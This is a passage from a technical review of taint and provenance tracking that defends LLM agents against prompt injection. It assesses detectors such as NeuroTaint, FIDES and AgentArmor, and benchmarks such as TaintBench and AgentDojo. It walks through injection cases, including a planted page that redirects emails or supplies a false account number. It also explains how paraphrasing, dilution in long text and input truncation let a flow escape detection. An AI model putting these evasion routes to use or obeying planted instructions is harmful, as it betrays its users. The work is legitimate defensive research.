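| Content the model already knows | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint's largest advantages are in reuse across sessions, implicit control influence, and the 140 controls where an agent uses a source and a sink without any flow between them. Most of FIDES's false alarms come from those controls. These false alarms are examples of over-tainting, which the join rule predicts.

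NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and sink only shared a topic, while FIDES did not flag five of them. NeuroTaint's developers describe such errors as lying near the decision boundary and stress that the detector does not fail broadly on ordinary negative cases. That is true of the other groups, but these 14 scenarios are the ones that test whether a detector can distinguish similar subject matter from an actual flow. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on a runtime defence that also tracks provenance, reports a related difficulty. Its failure analysis names legitimate reuse of content, along with rewritten parameters, as a challenge for content-based provenance checks.

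This weakness has little effect on TaintBench scores because only 7% of the benchmark's negative scenarios test it. If half of them did, and NeuroTaint still flagged every one, its precision would fall to about 0.65 and its F1 to about 0.77, even with no other false alarms (calculated). An agent that reads ten articles on a subject and bases its report on three may produce many such cases.

### A baseline at the level of chance

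FIDES gave the right answer in 202 of the 400 scenarios, about the same as random guessing. Flagging every scenario would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667, well above FIDES's 0.522. A score this low from a working security system is a reason to check how the experimenters connected it to the benchmark.

The results for individual frameworks suggest a fault in the FIDES baseline. FIDES raised no alarms in Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. In each of 12 other frameworks, it flagged eight of the ten negative scenarios. In AutoGen and LangGraph it flagged none of the negative scenarios but caught seven and eight of the ten positive ones, respectively. The scenarios in every framework come from a common set of templates, and a context label follows the same rule everywhere, so the limits of labels don't easily explain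 such large differences. The baseline may have raised no alarms in four frameworks because it didn't recognise their tools as sources or sinks. The NeuroTaint paper doesn't discuss this possibility. Recalculating the scores without those four frameworks raises FIDES's F1 only to 0.58 and leaves NeuroTaint's at 0.93, so the fault, if there is one, explains only a small part of the gap.

The baseline's misses also don't fit what a context label should do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines a basic planner with such a label, which should cover copied text, reworded text and implicit influence alike. The baseline nevertheless missed 15 of the 60 scenarios with copied text. Its recall was 75% for copied text and 74% for text reworded over several steps (arithmetic). These results undermine the developers' explanation that FIDES misses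 flows because they depend on rewriting, delayed reuse or control influence.

NeuroTaint's developers describe their FIDES baseline as relying mainly on labelled sources and sinks and on policies for tool calls, and as in effect treating a path from source to sink as strong evidence of propagation. Their description doesn't mention a context label or specify whether the agent hid data in variables or used a quarantined model. They state that they gave FIDES the same source and sink annotations as NeuroTaint, but with those annotations a faithfully implemented context label shouldn't miss nine of the ten scenarios involving a trusted source or an unlabelled tool. If FIDES lacked the labels it needed in those scenarios, they tested the labelling and not how labels spread.

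One can estimate what a faithful context label would have scored by assuming that it flags every sink call made after the agent has read the source in the same session, and that such calls occur in every scenario except the 40 clean ones and the 30 that cross sessions or agents. It would raise 170 correct alarms and 160 false ones. If memory also preserved the label, it would catch the remaining 30 flows too. All figures in the next table except those for FIDES and NeuroTaint are calculated from these assumptions.

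| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES as tested | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Alarm in every scenario | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Context label within a session | 0.515 | 0.850 | 0.642 |
| Context label preserved in memory | 0.556 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |

The estimate removes most of the evidence that labels miss flows within a session, but it does not improve their precision. A faithful label would raise more false alarms than the baseline did, up to 160 instead of 106. The precision of about 0.5 also reflects the benchmark's equal split between positive and negative cases; in the supplier example, precision was only 10%.

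In Costa and colleagues' formal model of FIDES, a tool that writes data to a store also writes the label there, and a later read returns both. But Ouyang and Hou (2026) object in *Memlineage* that planners like FIDES don't preserve labels when a model derives a new memory entry from untrusted text. The five detections out of 30 across sessions and agents may therefore reflect a gap in FIDES as well as faults in the baseline.

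A test on recorded runs also leaves out the full planner's main defence, which is hiding untrusted text from the planning model. Hiding the text changes which calls the agent makes, but it can't help if an ordinary agent has already read the text before a label checker judges the run. A policy may also deliberately permit a flow, such as an untrusted summary in an email to a trusted recipient. TaintBench counts that email as containing propagated content, so a detector that reports only policy violations would be marked as missing it, even though it applied its policy correctly.

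### Shared authorship and thresholds

TaintBench also resembles NeuroTaint, the detector that won. It groups the positive scenarios by the evidence needed to recognise them: an exact marker, overlapping strings, similar meaning, a match with a fragment of the source, or a counterfactual test. These groups correspond to the stages of NeuroTaint's analysis. This design is reasonable for finding out what each stage contributes, but it also means that each type of flow in the benchmark has a matching component in NeuroTaint. The benchmark may omit flows that none of these components covers.

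The developers fixed the labels and templates before comparing the detectors, and they used the same labels and the same rule of three alarms in five runs for both. They released NeuroTaint and TaintBench as open source, so others can repeat the test. But a team can still design its detector and its benchmark around the same ideas, even if it fixes the labels before the comparison. Many of the scenarios also adapt the same template to another framework, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

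NeuroTaint normally counts two texts as related if their semantic similarity reaches 0.60. For memories and other retrieved content the threshold is 0.85, and the developers add that "safe-control policies use a stricter semantic threshold of 0.95". If "safe-control policies" refers to the negative control scenarios, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the scenarios where any alarm would be false, and its result of one false alarm in 140 controls would depend partly on knowing the right answers in advance. The phrase could also refer to a type of policy that a user can select without knowing the answer. The developers found that F1 stayed fairly stable when they changed one threshold at a time to nearby values, but this test doesn't show how NeuroTaint would perform with the same semantic threshold for positive and negative scenarios.

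An independent rerun could settle both this question and the one about the baseline. A short literature search in October 2026 found no such rerun and no later study that used TaintBench to score another system. It did find papers that cite NeuroTaint, but these citations add no evidence about its accuracy. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in LLM agents, lists NeuroTaint beside CaMeL and FIDES as a defence based on information flow. *StealthBench* (2026), which measures how stealthily AI agents carry out cyberattacks, cites it as related work.

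### When the agent ignores the attacker

NeuroTaint's developers repeated the test with three other models running the agents. With the two Claude models, the recall of both detectors fell sharply.

| Model running the agents | NeuroTaint: precision / recall / F1 | FIDES: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.921 / 0.935 / 0.928 | 0.505 / 0.540 / 0.522 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.920 / 0.905 / 0.912 | 0.495 / 0.489 / 0.492 |
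| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.884 / 0.521 / 0.656 | 0.414 / 0.279 / 0.333 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.889 / 0.547 / 0.678 | 0.409 / 0.295 / 0.343 |

The developers suggest that stronger models refuse suspicious tool calls, which ends some attacks before the agent reaches the sink. But a scenario designed as positive is still scored as positive when the flow never happens. If Claude Opus 4.6 ignores a planted instruction and NeuroTaint correctly raises no alarm, this counts as a miss. A recall of 0.547 therefore doesn't mean that NeuroTaint overlooked 45% of the actual flows. The developers acknowledge that recall here reflects both the model's behaviour and the detector's ability, but their scores don't separate the two.

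Separating them would require labeling the individual runs. It is also unclear how the developers counted results in the two Claude rows. No whole number of scenarios out of 200 gives a recall of 0.547 or 0.521, so either these figures count individual runs or the total excludes some scenarios.

### A second model reviews the alarms

In another experiment, four language models each reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged and decided which actions a security filter should block. Only Claude Opus 4.6 improved on NeuroTaint's F1 of 0.928 for the whole benchmark. It dismissed all 16 false alarms and eight of the 187 correct ones, which raised F1 to 0.945. gpt-4.1-mini also dismissed all 16 false alarms, but F1 fell to 0.773 because it dismissed 61 correct ones too. F1 was 0.922 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.914 with gpt-4.1.

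The developers conclude that a strong model is more useful for reviewing flows that a tracker has found than for replacing the tracker. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. No reviewer judged all 400 runs by itself, so the tracker's contribution to the final score is unknown. The scoring also assumes that the reviewer should block the action in every positive scenario, although TaintBench's labels are explicitly not judgments of whether an action is harmful.

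The reviewer's instructions may also have made the task easier. The reviewer had to answer "safe" if the detector had probably flagged a benign case, and the examples given were topical overlap and the absence of propagation, which are two of the benchmark's own negative categories. The material for each case also included its "flow family". This was a strong hint about the answer if TaintBench assigned the family, but not if NeuroTaint did.

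### Detecting a flow and stopping an attack

TaintBench tests whether a system can identify a flow, while AgentDojo tests whether an agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker achieves a goal. A system can do well on one without doing well on the other. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a simple defence called Tool Filter, which asks a model at the start to remove all tools that the task doesn't need. With GPT-4o, Tool Filter cut the number of successful attacks from 152 to 20. TaintBench could not give Tool Filter a meaningful score because it never examines a flow.

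A strict planner that stores tool results in variables it can never read allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo, even without policy checks. But it completed only 38% of the Slack tasks when not under attack, compared with 93% for the undefended agent. Over-tainting also reduced task completion. On Slack tasks under attack, the basic planner completed 67.6% without policy checks and 9.5% with them. An enforcement test therefore needs to measure both attack success and task completion, since an agent that does nothing would resist every attack.

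The two methods can treat the same run very differently. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted description of each transaction but left the trusted amounts and dates visible. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount alone and changed the password. Costa and colleagues had expected the policy to block this task, but the agent completed it without violating the policy because it had never read the untrusted text. A benchmark that labelled the task in advance as dependent on the description would count the lack of an alarm as a missed detection.

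Attack success also depends on the model, which limits its value as a measure of a defence. Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage, which tracks the origins of an agent's memories and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted ones. A direct attack on an undefended agent with a strong model succeeded in only one of six AgentDojo banking cases. When they deliberately made the agent vulnerable to instructions in tool outputs, the attack succeeded in all six cases without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Six cases are very few, but the procedure shows what the defence contributes when the model no longer resists the attack.

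NeuroTaint's developers present it as an auditor that complements systems such as FIDES. It checks a run after the agent has finished and already sent any emails, and this adds 0.25 seconds per execution on average. The developers did not report attack success or task completion on AgentDojo. Comparing the systems as defences would require running NeuroTaint before each sink call, letting its verdict block the call, and counting the attacks that still succeed and the user's tasks that fail. NeuroTaint's 13 misses and 16 false alarms on TaintBench don't predict either count, particularly if attackers can adapt their text to the detector.

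## What the propagation graph of an agent's context looks like

A context label in effect connects every text the model has read to every later tool call. NeuroTaint connects a source to a call only if it finds evidence of influence. Both produce a graph in which an edge means that one item may have affected another. Researchers draw such graphs within a single model call, across an agent's run, and over the agent's source code.

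### Inside one model call

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each at its own position. In a transformer, the design behind most current LLMs, each position holds a list of numbers that is updated by a stack of layers, one after another. Most of the arithmetic works on one position at a time, and only attention moves information from one position to another, so attention supplies the edges of the propagation graph.

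Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a query for the position it is updating, and a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values, multiplied by a fixed matrix. Let *a*ₜₛ be the weight on an earlier position *s* when the head updates position *t*.

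Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, calculated how a small change in *h*ₛ, the numbers the head reads at *s*, alters its output *o*ₜ at *t*:

∂*o*ₜ/∂*h*ₛ = *a*ₜₛ · W_O [ W_V + (*v*ₛ − *ō*ₜ) *q*ₜᵀ W_K / √*d* ]

Here *q*ₜ is the query at *t*, *v*ₛ the value at *s*, *ō*ₜ the weighted average of the values, and *d* the dimension of the query. The three matrices W are fixed after training. The first term in the brackets is the change in what *s* contributes, and the second is the change in how much attention *s* receives. The weight *a*ₜₛ multiplies both, so if it is zero, a small change at *s* has no effect on *t* through this head.

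The effect of the supplier's page can spread through many heads and layers. To bound it, Xu and colleagues give each position *j* a number θ, which starts at 1 for positions inside the page and at 0 elsewhere. Each layer ℓ then updates it:

θ(*j*, ℓ+1) = Λ · θ(*j*, ℓ) + ρ · Σ *a*ⱼᵢ · *c* · θ(*i*, ℓ)

The sum runs over all earlier positions *i* and all heads. The factor *c* bounds everything in the previous formula except the attention weight. Λ bounds how much the layer can amplify a change that was already at *j*, and ρ does the same for a change that has just arrived from another position. All three factors vary with layer and position. Under the routing bound, a small change to the page alters the numbers at *j* by at most θ times the size of the change. This is a quantitative form of taint tracking, in which a position picks up taint from the positions it attends to, in proportion to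 how much it attends to them.

The proof goes layer by layer. The bound holds by definition before the first layer. If it holds after one layer, it also holds after the next. The chain rule splits the change at *j* after the next layer into a part that was already there and a part from each earlier position. The first term of the recurrence covers the part already at *j*, and the formula for a single head bounds the others because they must pass through attention heads. If no sequence of reads leads from the page to *j*, every term is zero.

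Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, the same attention weights in both, and all other factors equal to 1. The final position attends to the page with weight 0.1 and to a word in between with weight 0.4, and that word attends to the page with weight 0.5. After the first layer, θ is 0.5 at the word and 0.1 at the final position. After the second layer, θ at the final position is 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, half of which comes through the word. If the final position never attended to the page directly, the bound θ would still be 0.2. For the page to have an effect, some position must attend to it, but that need not be the position that produces the output. In the open model Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues found that the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input.

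### Reading and using are different things

The routing bound clears a source completely only if no route exists, but one almost always does, because the function that turns matches into weights gives every earlier position a weight above zero. In some models, certain layers attend only to a sliding window of positions, but otherwise each position attends to all the earlier ones. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so a context of 1,000 tokens has about 575 million weighted edges (calculated).

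The weights are not negligible either. Xu and colleagues studied 11,746 cases in which an input to Qwen3-8B reached the output. In every case, at least 11 heads put 1% or more of their attention on the input, and in the median case over 1,000 did.

Yet a head can attend strongly to a position without using anything from it. If the product of the matrices W_O and W_V is zero, the output is the same wherever the head attends. A second head can also attend to the same position and write the opposite of what the first head writes, which cancels it. In one call that Xu and colleagues examined, the model read a delimiter that the program had inserted into the prompt but did not use it in the output.

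Faint attention to a position does not prove that the position had no influence on the output, because the routing bound covers only small changes. A different text in the same place might attract far more attention. In Xu and colleagues' constructed example, a head produces one of two answers depending on whether a position holds −1 or 1. With −1, the head gives the position about two billionths of its attention and produces the default answer. With 1, it gives the position nearly all of its attention and produces the other answer. The position's value determines the answer in both cases. Similarly, in Denning's example of a branch that does not run, `b` keeps its value because `page` is 0. Xu and colleagues found no real flow with such faint attention in their data, but this does not prove that a tracker can safely delete faint edges.

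Attention weights don't bound the flow through state-space layers, which some newer models use in place of most attention layers. A state-space layer carries a running summary forward instead of looking back at each earlier position. A token affects the summary by adding to it and by setting how quickly the layer forgets what came before. Xu and colleagues show that the second effect doesn't depend on how strongly later positions read the token. A phrase on the supplier's page could therefore, in principle, weaken the user's earlier instruction without leaving any trace of its own content. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of their test models, has 21 state-space layers and four attention layers among its 42 layers, so its attention weights bound only part of the flow.

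### Across a run: NeuroTaint's provenance graph

A node usually stands for an event, because a graph of a whole run with a node for every token would be far too large to audit. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls NeuroTaint's version the Dynamic Context Provenance Graph. Each node is one tool call with its arguments, its taint labels and the session it belongs to. Memory reads and writes are also tool calls. Model outputs have no nodes, so the edge between two calls has to represent whatever the model did between them. Each edge has a label that gives the source, the type of evidence, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

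Suppose the agent reads the supplier's page and emails a summary to the colleague. Because the page recommends involving the finance department, the agent also writes "Could you call me today?" to the finance director. It then books a meeting room for an unrelated reason and saves the supplier's new account number in a note. A week later it reads the note and pays an invoice. The policy counts emailing, booking and paying as sinks.

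| From | To | Label | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_page` | `send_email`, summary to colleague | page | similar meaning | 0.74 |
| `read_page` | `send_email`, "Could you call me today?" | page | counterfactual test | 0.90 |
| `read_page` | `book_room` | none | the test finds no influence | no alarm |
| `read_page` | `save_note` | page | label stored with the note | no verdict yet |
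| `save_note` | `read_note` | page | retrieval restores the label | no verdict yet |
| `read_note` | `pay_invoice` | page | copied text | 1.00 |

The first two confidence values are invented. The last follows from NeuroTaint's formula for overlapping text, which divides the length of the shared text by that of the shorter text, so an account number copied in full scores 1. The 0.90 would be the judging model's reported confidence in its own answer, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability. A 0.90 from the judge therefore can't be compared with a 0.74 from a similarity score, even though both appear in the same field.

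The graph grows during the run, but NeuroTaint does not judge any source until a sink call. It then uses the graph to find every source that has a recorded path to that call.

NeuroTaint runs the counterfactual test only if it finds no source content in the arguments, so it can miss an influence. In the earlier version of the misdirected email, the agent sent the finance director the summary itself. NeuroTaint would find the summary in the body and skip the counterfactual test. The edge would then record that the page's content is in the email, but not that the page also determined who received it. That is enough to count the scenario as a detected flow on TaintBench, but not to enforce a policy that permits an untrusted body and requires a trusted recipient.

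### A node for each argument

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), developed at ByteDance, uses finer graphs. It treats the log of a run as if it were a program and builds three graphs from it. The control-flow graph shows the order of events and the reasons for each action, and its nodes include the model's calls and stated reasoning. The data-flow graph shows where values came from. The program dependence graph merges the dependencies from both. In all three graphs, the tool's name and each of its parameters are separate nodes.

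For the misdirected summary, the merged graph could have an edge from the user's request to the tool name `send_email`, one from the page to the body, and one from the address book to the recipient. The edge that matters for security runs from the page to the recipient, and the log does not record it. To infer such edges, AgentArmor gives an LLM the earlier prompts, the tool results and the agent's reasoning, and asks it to list the items that contributed to the call. A tool registry adds other flows missing from the log. For a tool that copies a code repository, for instance, the registry links the repository's web address to the new local folder.

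AgentArmor then spreads labels along the edges with the usual join rule. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 41% to 3%, while task completion without attacks fell from 73% to 72%. This suggests that joins can have little effect on task completion if the graph has few unnecessary edges.

The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. With GPT-4o, AgentArmor stopped 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless cases; with the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 85% and 8%. The bigger uncertainty is whether an attacker could persuade the LLM that draws the edges to leave one out, since that LLM also reads the attacker's text. The detailed tests provide little evidence on this because their nine types of attack are generic prompt injections that target the agent.

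Later systems also track arguments separately. *PACE* (2026) records separate origins for arguments, memory records and output fields, and its graph has different nodes for data, operations and resources. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the agent itself attaches pointers to the sources of each argument when it proposes a call, and a monitor blocks actions that are inconsistent with known legitimate runs. These pointers are easy to collect, but an injection that misleads the agent about the task might also mislead it about its sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* proposes extending this tracking past the call to link sources, arguments, outputs and whatever later uses the outputs.

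### Edges from a plan, and edges from fixed rules

All these graphs reconstruct a run from its log. In contrast, *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the agent draw a tool dependency graph before it reads any outside data. Each node is a planned tool call, and an edge means that one call needs another's response. For the summary, the plan would have an edge from `read_page` to `send_email`, with the email body marked as unknown until the agent reads the page. During the run, the agent may add calls that only read data, but not calls that change anything, so the page can't cause an extra email to the finance director.

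It can still supply an unknown argument. If the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, the account number comes from the page. An and colleagues recognise that an attack can succeed when the user's task and the attacker's need the same tool. Before filling in the argument, their agent may fake a call for any instruction it has found, simulate the result, and then treat the instruction as done. This may work against a planted instruction, but not against a false account number, which contains no instruction to fake.

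Fixed rules can also supply edges without any LLM. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, start with the chain of consecutive events in a log and add shortcuts:

- from a write to memory to a later read of the same entry
- from a tool result that contains an identifier to a later call that uses it
- between a model message and the tool calls it contains
- between a call and its result

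They then count the steps on the shortest path from a source to a sensitive action. If an agent reads a page at step 3, saves a note at step 6, recalls it at step 24 and makes a payment at step 25, the chain spans 22 steps but the shortest path has five.

Hossain and Haldar examined 454 pairs of injected text and sensitive action from long AgentDojo runs. The median distance was 23 steps along the chain and 12 through the graph, and the median difference within a pair was 9. Much of that difference comes from the links between calls and their results, though a call and its result are arguably one event. Without these links the median difference falls to 3, but 91% of the pairs still have a shortcut through the graph. On the banking tasks, where runs are short and agents save no notes, only 34% of pairs have one.

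The original chain remains in the graph, so every source has a path to every later action. The graph can show that a page is close to a payment, but it cannot rule out that the page influenced the payment. Hossain and Haldar call a path a candidate, not evidence of causation. Among the 274 pairs from the two OpenAI models they tested, the difference between the distances did not significantly predict whether the attack succeeded.

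A log can also contain an influence that carries no data. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) describes an attacker who tells an agent to read a protected password file. The policy blocks the read, but the reply "permission denied" reveals that the file exists, and the agent emails this fact to the attacker. No tool returned any secret data, so a tracker that follows tool results has nothing to label. Chinaei's system, ARM, adds a node for the refused call and an edge from it to the next call. Chinaei calls this edge counterfactual, but ARM runs no counterfactual test and adds the edge only because one event followed the other. A harmless call right after a refusal therefore gets the edge too. If an irrelevant call came between the refusal and the email, that call would get the edge instead of the email. ARM blocked all three attacks in Chinaei's evaluation, but three constructed scenarios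 can't show how often either problem would arise.

### In the source code

A graph of an agent's source code covers runs that haven't happened yet. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a tool that scans the code for sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and draws a small graph around each one. Each graph's nodes are the operation, the function that contains it, possible input sources, trust boundaries, guards and external effects. Most edge types have names such as `may_data_depend_on` or `may_guard`, because the edges record evidence and don't prove what an attacker can do.

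Cui's central illustration compares three tools that contain the same operation. In simplified form:

```
def tool_a(cmd):
    run(cmd)

def tool_b(cmd):
    cmd = "date"
    run(cmd)

def tool_c(cmd):
    if cmd in ALLOWED:
        run(cmd)
```

AgentSecGraph traces backwards from `run`. In `tool_a` it finds a dependency on the input. In `tool_b` a constant overwrites the input and ends the trace, so there is no edge. In `tool_c` the dependency remains, and the list of allowed commands appears as a possible guard. A search only for dangerous operations would report all three tools in the same way.

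Cui ran the tool on 67 public agent repositories with 37,542 source files. It found 23,866 candidate operations, and evidence of a path from a source to 9,821 of them (41.15%). It found a possible guard for 12.88%.

The other 58.85% may still be connected to agent inputs, because AgentSecGraph follows values mainly within local code and traces JavaScript and TypeScript less well than Python. It found a path for 84% of operations that write files, but only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of operations that control a browser. These differences may reflect what the analyser can follow more than how agents work. A path alone also does not establish a vulnerability. Of 22 behaviours that Cui reproduced separately, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one awaited disclosure, and 20 had safeguards or usage limits that ruled out a vulnerability under the tested conditions. The paper is a preprint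 and has not been peer reviewed.

In the code graph, `cmd` is a source because the model fills it in, but the graph can't show which text led the model to choose that value. Tracing the supplier's page to a command would require the attention graph to link the page to the model's output, the run graph to link that output to the tool's argument, and the code graph to link that argument to `run`.

### A join on a dense graph, and how to thin it

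The join rule only needs to know which nodes have a path to the current one:

label(*v*) = the join of label(*u*) over every node *u* with a path to *v*.

The strength of a path does not affect the label, so an attention weight of two billionths counts as much as one of 0.9. Nearly every position in a context has a path to the output, so the join marked all ten calls in the earlier example as untrusted, although the page had affected only one.

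How often this is wrong depends on what the context contains. In prompts from open-source programs, Xu and colleagues found that only 12–14% of inputs did not reach the output. Programmers usually insert an input because the model needs it. An agent's context also keeps old tool results that no longer matter, so its share of false edges is probably higher.

Semantic tracking can use the same join to combine labels but change the propagation graph. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, propagate only the labels of inputs that they estimate to have influenced the output. The next table shows how different methods would treat two edges from the supplier's page if each worked as intended. The page had no effect on the room booking, but it prompted the agent to write "Could you call me today?" to the finance director.

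| Method | Page → room booking | Page → message to finance director |
|---|---|---|
| Plain join | keeps the edge | keeps the edge |
| Matching text or meaning | deletes it | deletes it, wrongly |
| Testing the decision without the page | deletes it | keeps it |
| Asking an LLM for dependencies | deletes it | keeps it if the LLM notices the page's advice |
| Measuring attention | gives it a weight | gives it a weight |

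Labels such as "untrusted" either apply or don't, so a weight must be converted to a yes or a no before a policy can use it. Sightline does this with a trained classifier and a threshold chosen to limit missed flows. FIDES reduces the number of edges without an estimate. When it hides the page in a variable, the planning model has no tokens from the page to attend to, so the edge never forms.

The risk of losing a label by deleting a true edge grows with the number of steps. Suppose text from the page passes through ten steps, each a summary of the one before, and a method has a 99% chance of keeping each true edge. If the errors are independent, the label has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten steps. At 95% per step, the chance is about 60%. While the page itself remains in the context, the method has a new chance at every call to connect the page directly to that call. Once only a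 summary is left, one wrong deletion makes everything derived from that summary look trusted. The effect of a wrongly kept edge also spreads. If the page's label ends up on a note that the page did not affect, every later call that depends on the note inherits the label.

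## When content is reworded: matching meaning instead of strings

An agent usually summarises, translates or rewords a page before passing it on, and a tracker has to recognise that the result came from the page. In the supplier example, "From 1 March, invoices fall due after 14 days" became "they want paying within two weeks, starting in March". The two sentences share only the word "March". A French translation might keep the number 14, and a summary such as "new payment terms" would keep none of the original wording, so a tracker that compares strings can easily miss the flow in all three cases.

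*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested 26 detectors built on handwritten patterns against 60 prompt injections, most of them paraphrases. The detectors caught one. Adding a detector that also accepts synonyms from 15 fixed groups raised the number to 14. These detectors search for typical attack phrases and don't trace where text came from, but a flow tracker that relies on wording has the same weakness to paraphrasing.

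A context label remains when the content is reworded, but it also marks the unrelated room booking. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) accepts this imprecision on the grounds that nobody can decide in general whether text the model has read influenced its later decisions.

A test for similar meaning could link the paraphrase to the page and clear the booking. It could also miss the paraphrase, or flag an invoice reminder that the agent wrote from the user's own notes.

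### NeuroTaint's four tests

For each source that the provenance graph links to a sink call, NeuroTaint compares the source text *s* with each sink argument *t*. It has four tests, which it runs from the cheapest to the most expensive, stopping when the evidence is clear:

1. **Planted marker.** NeuroTaint adds a random identifier to the tool's result. The score is 1 if the identifier appears in *t*, and 0 otherwise.
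2. **Overlapping text.** The score is |LCS(*s*, *t*)| / min(|*s*|, |*t*|), where LCS is the longest common subsequence. The threshold is 0.15.
3. **Similar meaning.** An encoder, a small language model, turns each text into a vector **e**, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, **e**(*s*)·**e**(*t*) / (‖**e**(*s*)‖ ‖**e**(*t*)‖). The threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory or a document store.
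4. **Similar chunks.** NeuroTaint splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and takes the highest cosine between any chunk and *t*. The threshold is again 0.60, with a "coverage" of at least 0.10.

The marker gives the strongest evidence, since a random identifier is extremely unlikely to appear in an email by coincidence, but it only works if the agent copies it. Cai and colleagues expect the marker to survive most summaries that cut off the end of a long document, because NeuroTaint appends it to the text. The opposite seems more likely, because such a summary would lose appended text first.

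They give no formula for coverage. It presumably isn't the share of chunks that match, because one planted paragraph among forty would then score 0.025, too low to pass the test meant to detect it.

### The payment terms, test by test

Suppose first that the supplier's page contains only the sentence about invoices. The agent's paraphrase drops the marker, so the first test finds nothing.

The result of the second test depends on whether the overlap can have gaps. A common subsequence can have them, so "ace" is a subsequence of "abcde". The page's sentence and the paraphrase have a common subsequence of at least 15 characters, and the shorter sentence has 45, so the score is at least 0.33, well above the threshold. But "Book a meeting room for Tuesday", with 31 characters, also has a common subsequence of at least 15 with the page's sentence and scores at least 0.48. Such a test would flag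 almost any pair of English sentences, yet NeuroTaint flagged only one of the 140 ordinary controls in TaintBench. Cai and colleagues also refer to "contiguous lexical overlap" in one of their examples, so their software probably looks for unbroken runs. The longest run here is " March" with the space before it, which is 6 characters out of 45. That gives a score of 0.13, just too low for the test to flag the paraphrase.

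Three invented numbers per vector are enough to show how the third test works. Let the vector be (2, 3, 6) for the page's sentence and (2, 2, 1) for the paraphrase. Their lengths are 7 and 3, and the cosine is

(2×2 + 3×2 + 6×1) / (7×3) = 16/21 = 0.76.

This exceeds the 0.60 threshold, so NeuroTaint reports a flow. If the agent had retrieved the sentence from memory, the threshold would be 0.85 and the test would miss the same paraphrase. One argument for the stricter threshold is that a search usually returns text on the task's topic whether or not the agent uses it, but the stricter threshold also misses more rewordings.

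Now suppose the sentence is one of many on a long page about the supplier's history and products. The vector for the whole page might be (6, −2, 3), which also has length 7.

| Test | Threshold | Sentence alone | Sentence on a long page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | present | absent | absent |
| Overlap, unbroken run | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Similar meaning | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Similar chunks | 0.60 | not needed | 0.76 |

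The last column assumes that nothing else on the page matches a longer run of the paraphrase. The rest of the page dilutes the signal, and splitting the page into chunks restores it.

But the fourth test splits only the source. If the agent puts the payment terms into one sentence of a three-page report, the report's other sentences dilute the signal in the same way. A long argument can hide even copied text. A 22-character account number in a 1,000-character email scores 0.022 for overlap if the page is at least as long as the email. Cai and colleagues set the threshold low because sink arguments tend to be short, which is true of a payment but often not of an email or a report.

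By default, the encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, according to documentation quoted by luciancap001 in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. With that setting, text later in a long page or report would not affect the score. Cai and colleagues also expect the third test to recognise translations, but the repository for Sentence Transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* lists English as the model's language. An accurate French summary of an English page may therefore score poorly.

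### What becomes of a prompt's inputs

*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies how often and how models reword their input. The divide is between natural language (NL) and programming language (PL), and data crosses it when a program puts a value into a prompt and when the model returns text that the program may show to a person, parse or run. The study covers 4,154 Python files from GitHub that call LLMs. GPT-5.2 inferred a plausible value for each variable in the prompts and then answered the prompts, which gave 9,083 input-output pairs.

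The taxonomy has 24 labels along two dimensions, the form of the output and how much of the input it preserves. The output can be natural language, structured data such as JSON, or something executable.

| What survives | Example label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | key terms repeated | 41.2% |
| Meaning, in other words | paraphrase | 14.4% |
| Main points | general summary | 5.0% |
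| A signal, such as a score or a yes | binary decision | 3.8% |
| Nothing visible | input ignored | 13.2% |

Several labels apply to 45.5% of the inputs. Another 38.2% guided the model in writing new content, which can preserve much of the input or hardly any of it. The model copied whole phrases or sentences in only 1.6% of the pairs. A string matcher would therefore often find a shared keyword but seldom a passage long enough to identify the source.

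GPT-5.2 also assigned the labels. On a sample of 200 pairs, its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

To test how the labels affect taint analysis, Xu, Meng and colleagues took 62 files containing a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database. Reviewers examined 353 pairs of an input and an operation, and judged that in 110 of them an attacker who controlled the input could affect the operation.

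| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
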